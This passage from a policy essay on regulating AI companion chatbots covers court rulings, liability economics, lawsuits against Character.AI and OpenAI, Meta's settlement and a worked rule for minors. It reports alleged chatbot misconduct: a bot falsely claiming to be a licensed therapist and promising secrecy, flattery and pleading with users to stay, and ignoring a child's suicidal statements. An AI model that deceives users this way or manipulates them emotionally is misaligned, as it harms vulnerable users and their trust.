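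But the court kept the block on rules about using children's data and on manipulative designs, or "dark patterns", because they were too vague. The data rules depended on undefined terms such as "materially detrimental" and "well-being". Both sides could claim some success. NetChoice counts five of the six main provisions it challenged as still blocked. Johnson (2026), who had filed a brief supporting California, emphasises in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court lifted most of the order. The case went back to the district court, and Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the law might go unenforced for some time.

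Vagueness is a serious risk for the companion laws too. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, questioned where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins under New York's law. The law doesn't define "flattery", and California's "excessive" flattery isn't much clearer. A rule that a chatbot must not ask another question after a user says goodbye would be easier to follow and test.

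A precise rule can still be unconstitutional. A rule about what a chatbot may say is more likely to count as a restriction on content, which the government must justify under a much stricter standard. Limits on notifications, memory or session length may be easier to defend because they depend less on what the chatbot says.

Courts can block even a precise limit. Virginia tried to restrict under-16s to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent agreed to more. A federal judge blocked the law on February 27, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). An appeals panel then voted 2–1 to leave the block in place while the state appeals, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* reports. California's default limits on companions work in much the same way, since only a parent can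 raise them. California could argue that time with a chatbot differs from access to other people's speech, but whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech is also in dispute.

Companies can also object that required messages force them to speak for the state. NetChoice challenged California's mental health warnings for social media in October 2026 and New York's in November. A similar Colorado measure is already blocked, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. Courts are generally more willing to uphold required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, so "you are talking to an AI" should be easier to defend than a warning that companions damage mental health. A break reminder that gives the time spent and offers to end the chat is closer to a factual disclosure.

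States have won other cases. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely upheld a California law against addictive social media feeds for minors. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick (2026), in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling*, criticised the judges for leaving out evidence that social media's effects on children are more complicated than they described. Appeals courts have reached different results on related laws, so the same companion rule could survive in one state and fail in another.

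Drafters can prepare for a court striking down part of a design code. California's and New York's new laws both provide that the rest of the law would stay in force. That works best if each safeguard can operate without the others, so that losing a ban on flattery doesn't also disable the crisis protocol or the limit on session length.

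## Make harm costly through liability

Liability makes Wren pay if a missing safeguard leads to harm, often under laws much older than chatbots, but lets the company decide which safeguards to build. The threat of a lawsuit protects users only if Wren expects to lose more from it than it would gain by dropping the safeguard.

### What a lawsuit is expected to cost

The expected yearly cost of dropping a safeguard is

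s × (w × A + D + T).

Here, s is the extra chance each year that someone sues because the safeguard is gone, w is the chance that the company then loses, and A is the award. D is the cost of defending the case, and T is the profit lost when customers stop trusting the company. The company bears D and T even if it wins.

Suppose Wren bars under-18s from open-ended chat. Lifting the limit would earn it another $2 million a year but add a 10% chance each year of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Wren expects to lose half of such lawsuits and pay $40 million for each loss. Win or lose, each lawsuit would also cost it $4 million in legal defence and $6 million in lost trust. The expected cost is 0.10 × (20 + 4 + 6), or $3 million a year, which exceeds the $2 million gain, so Wren keeps the limit.

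That figure assumes a quick trial, even odds and a company that can pay. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, keeping each earlier change in place.

| Change | Expected cost per year | Does Wren keep the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 million | Yes |
| Wren pays the award five years later and discounts future costs by 10% a year | $2.2 million | Yes |
| Causation is hard to prove, so the chance of losing falls to 20% | $1.5 million | No |
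| Wren can pay only $10 million of the award | $1.1 million | No |

Causation is hard to prove because a suicide usually has several causes, and a family that sues must show that the chatbot made a difference. Proving it is even harder for gradual harm such as dependence.

In the third row, an award of about $81 million would restore the expected cost to $2 million, which is one argument for punitive damages. A larger award would make no difference in the last row, because Wren would still pay only $10 million.

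In the last row, nearly nine-tenths of the expected cost comes from legal defence and lost trust, so lawsuits can influence companies before any plaintiff has won. But if families would sue Wren just as often with the limit as without it, s is zero and the threat of lawsuits gives Wren no reason to keep the limit.

### Companies that can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 article by the economist Steven Shavell, shows that a company takes too little care when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, because it ignores the part it would never have to pay.

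Suppose Wren owes $60 million for each death its chatbot causes. The table adds the yearly cost of Wren's safeguards to the damages it expects to pay, in millions of dollars.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a death | Total if Wren can pay 60 | Total if it can pay 40 | Total if it can pay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 6.0 | 4.0 | **1.0** |
| Crisis referrals | 1.0 | 4% | 3.4 | **2.6** | 1.4 |
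| Crisis referrals, age checks and chat limits | 2.5 | 1% | **3.1** | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Bold marks the cheapest choice in each column. As Wren's assets shrink, its cheapest choice changes from full safeguards to crisis referrals alone and then to no safeguards, although its chatbot is equally dangerous in every column.

Shavell showed that a negligence rule works better against this problem than strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. Under negligence, Wren owes nothing if it took reasonable care. If a court would count only the full set of safeguards as reasonable care, Wren could spend $2.5 million on that set and owe no damages. Wren would now choose the full set over crisis referrals alone if it had $40 million to lose, but with only $10 million to lose, it would still adopt no safeguards.

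Character.AI had few assets compared with the claims it could face. Its December auction raised about $45 million. In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million. Seven awards of that size would use up nearly all of the auction money before the company paid any other creditor. A buyer in bankruptcy usually takes a business free of most old claims, so the new owner may owe nothing for past harm.

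The company's early history fits the theory too. The Kentucky Attorney General quotes a 2023 interview in which co-founder Noam Shazeer explained why Google had not released an earlier chatbot he had helped build. He said it was a matter of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain", and that a startup could move faster. This reasoning is close to Shavell's, although Shazeer wasn't talking specifically about damages, and a startup also has less reputation to lose.

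The theory doesn't explain why Character.AI kept its under-18 limit as it ran out of money. Besides the company's need for a buyer, one reason may be that a court can order a company to change its product even if the company can't pay a fine.

Claimants also sued defendants with more money. Kentucky sued the two founders personally, and the bereaved mother who sued in 2024 included Google in her suit. This reduces Shavell's problem, but *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's internet law blog, warns that companies may stop letting outside developers use their models if they can be liable for every app built on them.

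### Four grounds for a lawsuit

| Ground | What the claimant must generally show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury | Wren launches without an age check, though a practical one exists |
| Failure to warn | The company should have known of a danger, and a warning would have made a difference | Wren knows that long chats weaken its crisis safeguards but doesn't tell parents |
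| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Wren ignores staff reports that the helpline message has stopped appearing |
| Consumer protection | The company misled customers or treated them unfairly | Wren advertises an hourly break reminder after removing it |

Dropping a safeguard can strengthen a design or negligence claim, because it shows that the company knew of the risk and that a safer product was practical. American courts generally don't let claimants use a safeguard added after an injury to prove fault, because companies might then avoid fixing problems for fear of seeming to admit fault.

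Consumer protection law is the most direct legal means of enforcing a voluntary promise, because advertising a safeguard and not providing it can count as deception. A state can usually seek penalties without proving that the deception injured a particular person. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

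But a company can reduce this risk by promising less. A claimant suing a company like xAI, which promised little about its companions, might have to argue instead that the companions' design was defective.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Conway did not decide whether the company was at fault, because a judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim.

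Character.AI had argued that software isn't a product, so product liability law didn't apply. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in it, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

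She also allowed claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices to proceed, along with claims that Google shared responsibility. She dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, partly because she did not consider the conduct outrageous enough.

The post on Eric Goldman's blog calls the distinction between an app's defects and its content illusory, because nobody can describe the defect without discussing what the app does. This objection is strong for sycophancy, which involves both design and content, but weaker for a missing age check, which a court can examine without reading any conversations.

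In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia and with families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death, and other courts can disagree with Conway. The settlement terms were not public, which also weakens the warning to other companies. Finch can't tell whether a similar death would cost it $1 million or $50 million.

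### The cases still in court

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm conversations in the year before he died. If they prove this, the case will be a clear example of a voluntary safeguard eroding. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that is true, repeated crisis referrals can fail to reduce harm.

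In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Families in San Francisco do not yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for injuring a user.

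States have brought their own cases. Kentucky is suing Character.AI for a permanent court order, civil penalties and the company's profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state alleges that one child told the app about 50 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app neither alerted her parents nor tried to connect her with help. If a company is bankrupt, a court order to keep specific safeguards would probably achieve more than a fine.

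Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also announced suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry.

The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, so the complaints are not eight independent assessments of the evidence. But the states filed separately, so OpenAI may have to defend itself in several courts, and winning one case wouldn't necessarily end the others.

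### Speech and Section 230

Companies can argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In *Garcia*, Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", so Character.AI could raise the argument again later. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University.

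In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Conway doubted that the chatbot's output is speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that she was wrong. The free-speech group FIRE says that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades, and that a company has no automatic right to appeal a ruling like Conway's immediately. The case then settled before trial.

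If higher courts accept the speech defence, families will find it much harder to win claims over a chatbot's output. Claims that a company lied about its safeguards should be less vulnerable to that defence, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

Section 230, a 1996 US law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It generally protects a social network when one user posts something harmful about another. The defence is weaker for a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the replies. It could still help apps where users write the characters' personalities, since the company could argue that a user supplied part of the harmful content. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it asked Conway to dismiss the case.

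### What the social media cases achieved

Social media companies have faced similar claims for longer, and some have reached a jury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta alone took in that much about every 16 minutes in 2025. But it was a test case for thousands of others, and 3,000 awards of that size would come to $18 billion.

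The companies then avoided several more verdicts by settling. YouTube reached a confidential settlement with a 15-year-old in June, according to CNA's *YouTube settles with teen averting new US addiction trial* (2026). Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all settled the first school district's case. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, pointed out that the companies had chosen that case to go first. In late October Meta settled with two more teenagers, one of them after jury selection had begun.

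The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state and change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18. Some of the terms depend on what its rivals do.

| | If Meta acts alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Two hours | One hour |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payment over ten years | Under $13 billion | About $17 billion |

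Only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block. Meta must also stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has, silence notifications during school hours and improve its age checks. An independent auditor will have access to company information and can take concerns to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). That should make breaches easier to detect.

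The conditional terms address the problem in the game between Wren and Finch, where a company that is alone in keeping a restriction loses users to its rival. Meta (2026) said the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. This position is partly self-interested, because matching rules would reduce Meta's disadvantage, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The full payment depends on Google and TikTok each contributing about $5.3 billion and changing their products, which they may refuse to do.

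The money is a modest burden for Meta. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.8% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Florida stayed out of the deal, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts", according to the Free Speech Center. The time limits may matter more, because they directly restrict the engagement that Meta sells to advertisers.

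The settlement also includes terms that a legislature might not have been able to impose. Critics cited by Calvert say some of them would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. A court has blocked Virginia's attempt to limit teenagers' time on social media, but Meta agreed to a limit. Meta's obligations last ten years and bind no other company.

It is too early to know whether teenagers will be better off. The California Attorney General lists no specific limit on chatbots, so a teenager who reaches Instagram's limit could spend the next hour with a companion chatbot.

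### Did lawsuits change the safeguards?

Several companion safeguards appeared soon after a lawsuit, including Character.AI's separate model for teenagers and OpenAI's parental controls. In December 2025 OpenAI also added principles for users under 18 to the written rules that guide its models. The Bloomberg Government article, written by defence lawyers, describes such changes as preparation for possible investigations.

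Timing alone is weak evidence that a lawsuit caused a safety change. Suppose a company announces four safety changes a year at random times. There is about a 49% chance that at least one will come in the two months after any given lawsuit, even if lawsuits have no effect. For a company facing more than a dozen suits, almost every change will closely follow one of them.

A safeguard can also take months to build, so a company that releases one four weeks after a lawsuit may have started work before anyone sued. And a news story about a death can prompt both a lawsuit and a new safeguard. Internal documents that record when and why the company began work could help show whether the lawsuit prompted the safeguard.

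Meta's settlement is much better evidence because the court judgment requires the changes. After newspapers reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, the company added several protections. Ortutay reports that child safety experts and some former employees have long called these window dressing. The stricter time limits came only after a trial had begun. They also came late, since a child who was 13 when the states sued in 2023 was 15 or 16 by the time Meta settled.

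### When liability drives useful services away

Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the harm in front of them but miss the less visible benefits, so they may discourage systems that do more good than harm.

Suppose Wren's app prevents ten suicides a year, contributes to two, and earns $5 million in profit. Under strict liability, two awards of $6 million each would cost more than that profit, so Wren would close the app, and eight more people would die each year. The families of the two who died can sue Wren, but the people the app saved don't pay Wren for saving them.

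A negligence rule can avoid this result. If $1 million of safeguards counts as reasonable care and prevents one of the two deaths, Wren can pay for them, owe no damages for the other and keep $4 million. This works only if Wren can tell in advance what a court will consider reasonable. If it can't, it may refuse to discuss suicide at all, or shut out everyone who seems vulnerable.

Character.AI's under-18 limit could be such overcaution, or it could have protected many children. To know which, someone would have had to measure how many teenagers the chats were helping and how many they were harming before the limit took effect.

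Liability can discourage a company from making that measurement. If Wren asks users whether they have tried and failed to cut down, their answers may become evidence against it, whereas if it never asks, a claimant has to argue that it should have known. A law requiring every company to run the survey would remove the advantage of not asking.

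## Choose among the approaches and monitor the result

Lawmakers can combine the three approaches, since the user surveys a company is required to run also create evidence that injured users can take to court. They still have to decide which approach to rely on most for each safeguard, because a rule that works for a helpline message may be useless against flattery.

### Four questions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that help decide whether to control accident risks in general by making companies pay for harm or by regulating them beforehand.

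1. *Who knows more about the risk?* If the company does, liability has an advantage because it lets the company choose the precaution. If a regulator knows as much, it can simply require the precaution.

2. *Can the company pay for the harm?* If it can't, the threat of a lawsuit loses much of its force.

3. *Will the victims sue?* People who don't know that a product harmed them, or can't prove it, usually won't.

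4. *What does each approach cost to run?* Courts act only after harm, while regulators have to inspect companies that may never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) adds that this lets courts examine a company's conduct in more detail.

Companies that make AI companions know far more about the risk than regulators do, because they hold the conversations and the A/B test results. That favours liability. But many specialist apps couldn't pay the damages for a death, and people who slowly become dependent rarely sue, which favours regulation.

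Whether testing or liability costs less to run depends on how often harm leads to a lawsuit. Suppose testing an app costs $20,000 a year and a lawsuit costs the two sides a combined $8 million. Testing 300 apps would cost $6 million a year, so liability would be cheaper if it led to fewer than three lawsuits every four years. Testing a random 60 apps each year would cost $1.2 million.

A duty of care has some of the advantages of both, so it suits risks that only the company can see and that few people would sue over.

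Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally best. A regulator that can't tell which companies are most dangerous will set a standard too low for some of them. Liability gives those companies a reason to exceed the standard if they can pay damages, and the standard restrains companies that can't.

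### Match the approach to the safeguard

The table applies the four questions to the six safeguards. Bold marks the approach to rely on most. These are judgements, not research findings.

| Safeguard | Duty of care | Design rule | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals | Useful for long chats, where the company can best see its model failing | **Main approach:** the required response is clear and cheap to test | Strong support: families often sue after a death |
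| Break reminders | Little needed: a regulator can measure the effect itself | **Main approach:** a rule can require a measurable result | Weak: few people would sue over a missing reminder |
| Sexual-content limits for minors | Useful for new formats that a rule doesn't mention | **Main approach:** testers can check a clear limit | Useful against companies that can pay |
| Age assurance | Weak alone: a company gains users from a lax check | **Main approach:** one maximum error rate can apply to every company | Useful: a missing check is easy to prove |
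| Limits on minors' open-ended chat | Useful for finding minors who pose as adults | **Main approach:** rivals can't lawfully take the users | Weak against small companies that can't pay |
| Limits on sycophancy and emotional pressure | **Main approach:** the company has the data to see gradual change | Useful for a few specific acts, such as pleading with a user to stay | Weak for gradual harm, stronger if the company lied |

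Liability deserves more weight for general assistants, because companies such as Meta can pay large awards. A duty of care needs a regulator that can demand records and understand them. A state without such a regulator would do better to ban a few specific kinds of emotional pressure and let its attorney general enforce the ban.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether a company that follows the rules can still lose a lawsuit. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages useful products. In their theory, meeting a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. A reduced penalty seems better for companions, because a company that got full immunity for displaying a helpline number would have little legal reason to do more for a suicidal user.

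### The case for lighter rules

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, would rely much less on broad duties and bans. Parents could turn on a "child flag" when they set up a phone, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. Parents could also control time limits, rewards and flattering language. Companies would develop shared standards on emotional dependence and self-harm, building on existing steps such as Meta's rule that a parent must approve a teenager's access to AI characters. Ambrose still supports some legal requirements, including crisis protocols and labels on paid content in a chatbot's answers.

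The plan has advantages. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, and parents who thought a chatbot was helping their lonely 16-year-old could allow it. Ambrose points out that a companion is available when no trusted adult is, and that a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans. The plan would also avoid the overblocking that a vague duty of care can cause.

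The plan's main weakness is that it protects only teenagers whose parents turn on the flag. If the parents of 60 teenagers in 100 do, the other 40 look like adults to every app, and they may be the ones who get the least supervision. Companies would also have the same reason to break voluntary standards as before. Ambrose argues that removing flattery from chatbots would take away much of what people came for. But that also means a company may lose users to its rivals if it is the only one to remove the flattery.

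### The case for approval and recall

The Brookings proposal by law professor Gaia Bernstein would treat companions more like drugs and medical devices. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot stays within guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. After launch, a regulator could take the product off the market until the company fixed it. Companies would have to report harm and changes in use.

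A recall power can work even if regulators seldom use it. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, partly because companies know regulators could order them. Software is also easy to recall. Carmakers already fix some defects by remote update, and a companion company could switch off a harmful feature the same way. Because every company would face the same threat of a recall, a company that made its app safer would be less likely to lose users to a rival with weaker safeguards.

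Bernstein says the proposed bans on companions for minors are really recalls, because a redesigned product could return. Drug regulation works similarly. More than a third of US drug applications receive a letter listing problems to fix, and most companies that reapply eventually win approval.

Still, it would be hard to prove before launch that a companion is safe. If a chatbot caused one suicide attempt a year for every 10,000 users, a trial would have to follow about 30,000 people for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Companies also change their models often, so a regulator would have to decide which updates needed new approval. Large companies could afford the trials more easily than small ones.

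A sudden recall could also hurt people who depend on the product, including those it helps. Fraser and colleagues recommend introducing restrictions gradually, with adequate notice. Recall would therefore work best as a last resort against a company that repeatedly fails tests. The regulator should remove only the feature that failed unless the whole product is dangerous.

### Put a backstop behind a voluntary code

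Lawmakers can also give legal force to a code that companies write and a regulator approves. Australia does this, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues consider this approach more credible than OpenAI's self-regulation or the first New York and California companion laws, partly because industry contributes its expertise, but they warn that close contact with companies can make a regulator too sympathetic to them. The Australian code requires platforms that distribute AI models to make their customers comply, which helps it reach small developers.

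Without a special regulator, consumer protection law can still be used against a company that breaks its promises. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that a chatbot had falsely presented itself as a licensed mental health professional. Chatbots can also make promises that nobody at the company wrote. Jones reports that when two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, it promised that whatever they shared "stays just between you and me". The company has since offered users' conversations for sale in its bankruptcy.

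A company can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. A code could make this harder by requiring members to keep their promises for three years and give six months' public notice before leaving, so that leaving early would also break a promise.

Legislators can also pass a stricter rule that takes effect only if companies miss a target. For example, the law might require face scans or document checks if too many test accounts still get past the existing age checks by a set date. Companies would gain nothing by waiting for a bill to fail, because the law would already exist. Each company needs its own target, since a small app might otherwise ignore the code and rely on others to meet the target. The industry also needs an overall target, in case teenagers move to other apps.

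### When competitors agree on limits

A joint code can break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, even well-meant ones. Starting in 1952, the National Association of Broadcasters, to which about 70% of American television broadcasters belonged, ran a code that limited advertising, among other things. It allowed network-affiliated stations at most nine and a half minutes an hour of commercials and other non-programme material in weekend children's programmes, and 16 minutes in most other programmes outside prime time.

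In 1979 the Justice Department sued, alleging that the code restricted the supply of advertising time. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), the judge found one rule automatically unlawful, a ban on advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. The judge left the time limits for a trial, but the association settled first.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) barred the association for ten years from limiting the amount, length or placement of television advertising. The limits on children's advertising ended with the others, although no court had found them unlawful. NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* reported that broadcasting officials thought the code's remaining restrictions might eventually go too. The association soon abandoned the code.

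An agreement between Wren and Finch to limit session length could face a similar challenge. A court might accept that the limit protected children, but the companies couldn't be sure in advance. Under the broadcasters' judgment, each member could still set its own limits, and members could lobby together for legislation. Companion companies could therefore agree on how to test for flattery, publish their results, and ask legislators to set the time limits. If they wanted to set limits jointly, they would be safer if a statute clearly authorised the code and a public authority actively supervised it.

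### A worked example: minors' open-ended chat

Suppose a state wants to turn Wren's restriction on minors' open-ended chat into a rule for every company from January 1, 2028.

1. *Draft the obligation.* The state might write:

> A provider must not let a user under 18 hold an open-ended conversation with an AI companion, whether in text, by voice, or inside a game or story. It must treat every user as under 18 unless an approved check indicates otherwise, and must restrict an adult account within 14 days if its use suggests that the user is under 18. A general assistant may answer questions from a user under 18 if it does not play a continuing character or claim a personal relationship with the user.

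Companies must give existing users 60 days' notice, reduce their access in steps and keep crisis help available throughout.

2. *Make it bind a purchaser.* The obligation should apply to whoever runs the service and to any company that controls it. An owner must notify the regulator 60 days before a sale, and the buyer must accept the obligation in writing. The broadcasters' judgment similarly bound the association's "successors, and assigns".

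A voluntary promise might not bind a company's buyer, but a statute that covers every provider would. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale of Character.AI over children's privacy (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). An investment fund wholly owns the buyer (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). A sale order that bound only the buyer might achieve little if the buyer resold the app or ran out of money.

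3. *Set a baseline.* Measurement should start at least six months before the rule takes effect. Existing figures aren't enough. Brookings cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers had used AI companions for personal interaction, such as friendship or emotional support, but this doesn't say how many hours they spent.

The state could pay researchers to recruit 4,000 teenagers there and 4,000 in similar states without the rule. With the families' consent, software would record how long the teenagers spent on each chatbot, but not their conversations. The teenagers would report how much of their time on general assistants was personal chat. Companies would supply weekly totals by users' declared age. They should be able to do this because they already collect usage data. If a company deletes children's conversations to protect their privacy, it should keep those totals, or part of the baseline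 will be lost.

4. *Measure exposure as well as compliance.* Suppose personal chat in the comparison states grows by 10% in a year. The table shows weekly hours of open-ended companion chat per 1,000 teenagers in the state with the rule.

| Where teenagers chat | Before the rule | Expected a year later without it | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that companies identify as minors' | 300 | 330 | 15 |
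| Accounts with false adult ages | 200 | 220 | 260 |
| General assistants and apps that ignore the rule | 100 | 110 | 185 |
| Total | 600 | 660 | 460 |

Minors' accounts had 315 fewer hours than expected, and the other two rows together had 115 more. The displacement rate is therefore 37%, and total hours are only 30% lower than expected. The researchers should also report the heaviest users' hours separately.

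5. *Measure what users lose.* The researchers ask both groups of teenagers whether they have anyone to talk to when they are upset. Suppose the share who say no rises from 12% to 15% in the state with the rule, and from 12% to 13% elsewhere. The rule appears to have added two percentage points, though with groups of this size the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about four.

The researchers should ask after one month and again after a year. In the Brookings panel discussion *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke attributed users' protests against new safeguards to addiction. Ambrose says research doesn't support calling chatbot use an addiction. Asking twice can show whether the loss lasts, though it won't settle that dispute. A teenager who is upset for a few weeks may be getting over a habit, while one who still has nobody to talk to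 a year later has probably lost something useful.

6. *Arrange independent testing.* The regulator chooses the testers and pays them from a levy on companies, and the law protects them from lawsuits for opening test accounts. Twice a year, adult testers open 100 accounts at each large company with a declared age of 15. They open another 100 with adult birthdates but write like 14-year-olds. They also test a random sample of small apps. The regulator publishes the results by company name.

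A company fails the test if more than five of its 100 declared minors can start an open-ended chat. If its block fails 2% of the time, the company has less than a 2% chance of failing the test. A company whose block fails 12% of the time has about the same chance of passing.

7. *Fix a date and thresholds for action.* The state publishes the first year's results in early 2029. If a result crosses its threshold, the consequence takes effect on July 1, 2029, unless the legislature votes to stop it.

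| Measure | Threshold | Result in this example | Consequence if crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared minors who reach open-ended chat | More than 5 of 100 accounts | 3 at Wren | A fine, then recall of the chat feature after a second failure |
| Accounts that write like minors but stay unrestricted after 14 days | More than 25 of 100 | 40 at Wren | A stricter age check at that company |
| Fall in total hours compared with the expected figure | Less than 25% | 30% | Tighter limits on personal chat in general assistants |
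| Displacement rate | More than 50% | 37% | App stores must remove apps that break the rule |
| Teenagers with nobody to talk to | An added 3 percentage points or more | 2 points | Limited chat with a parent's consent, under the duty of care |

In this example, Wren blocks the minors it knows about but misses too many who pose as adults, so it has to adopt a stricter age check. That will inconvenience adults, and the state should count how many leave because of it. Reaching the last threshold would loosen the rule, because a restriction can also do harm. The result is close to that threshold, so the researchers repeat the survey within six months.

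The thresholds are only examples. A state should publish its own before the first results arrive, because afterwards companies and campaigners will each argue for the figures that suit them.
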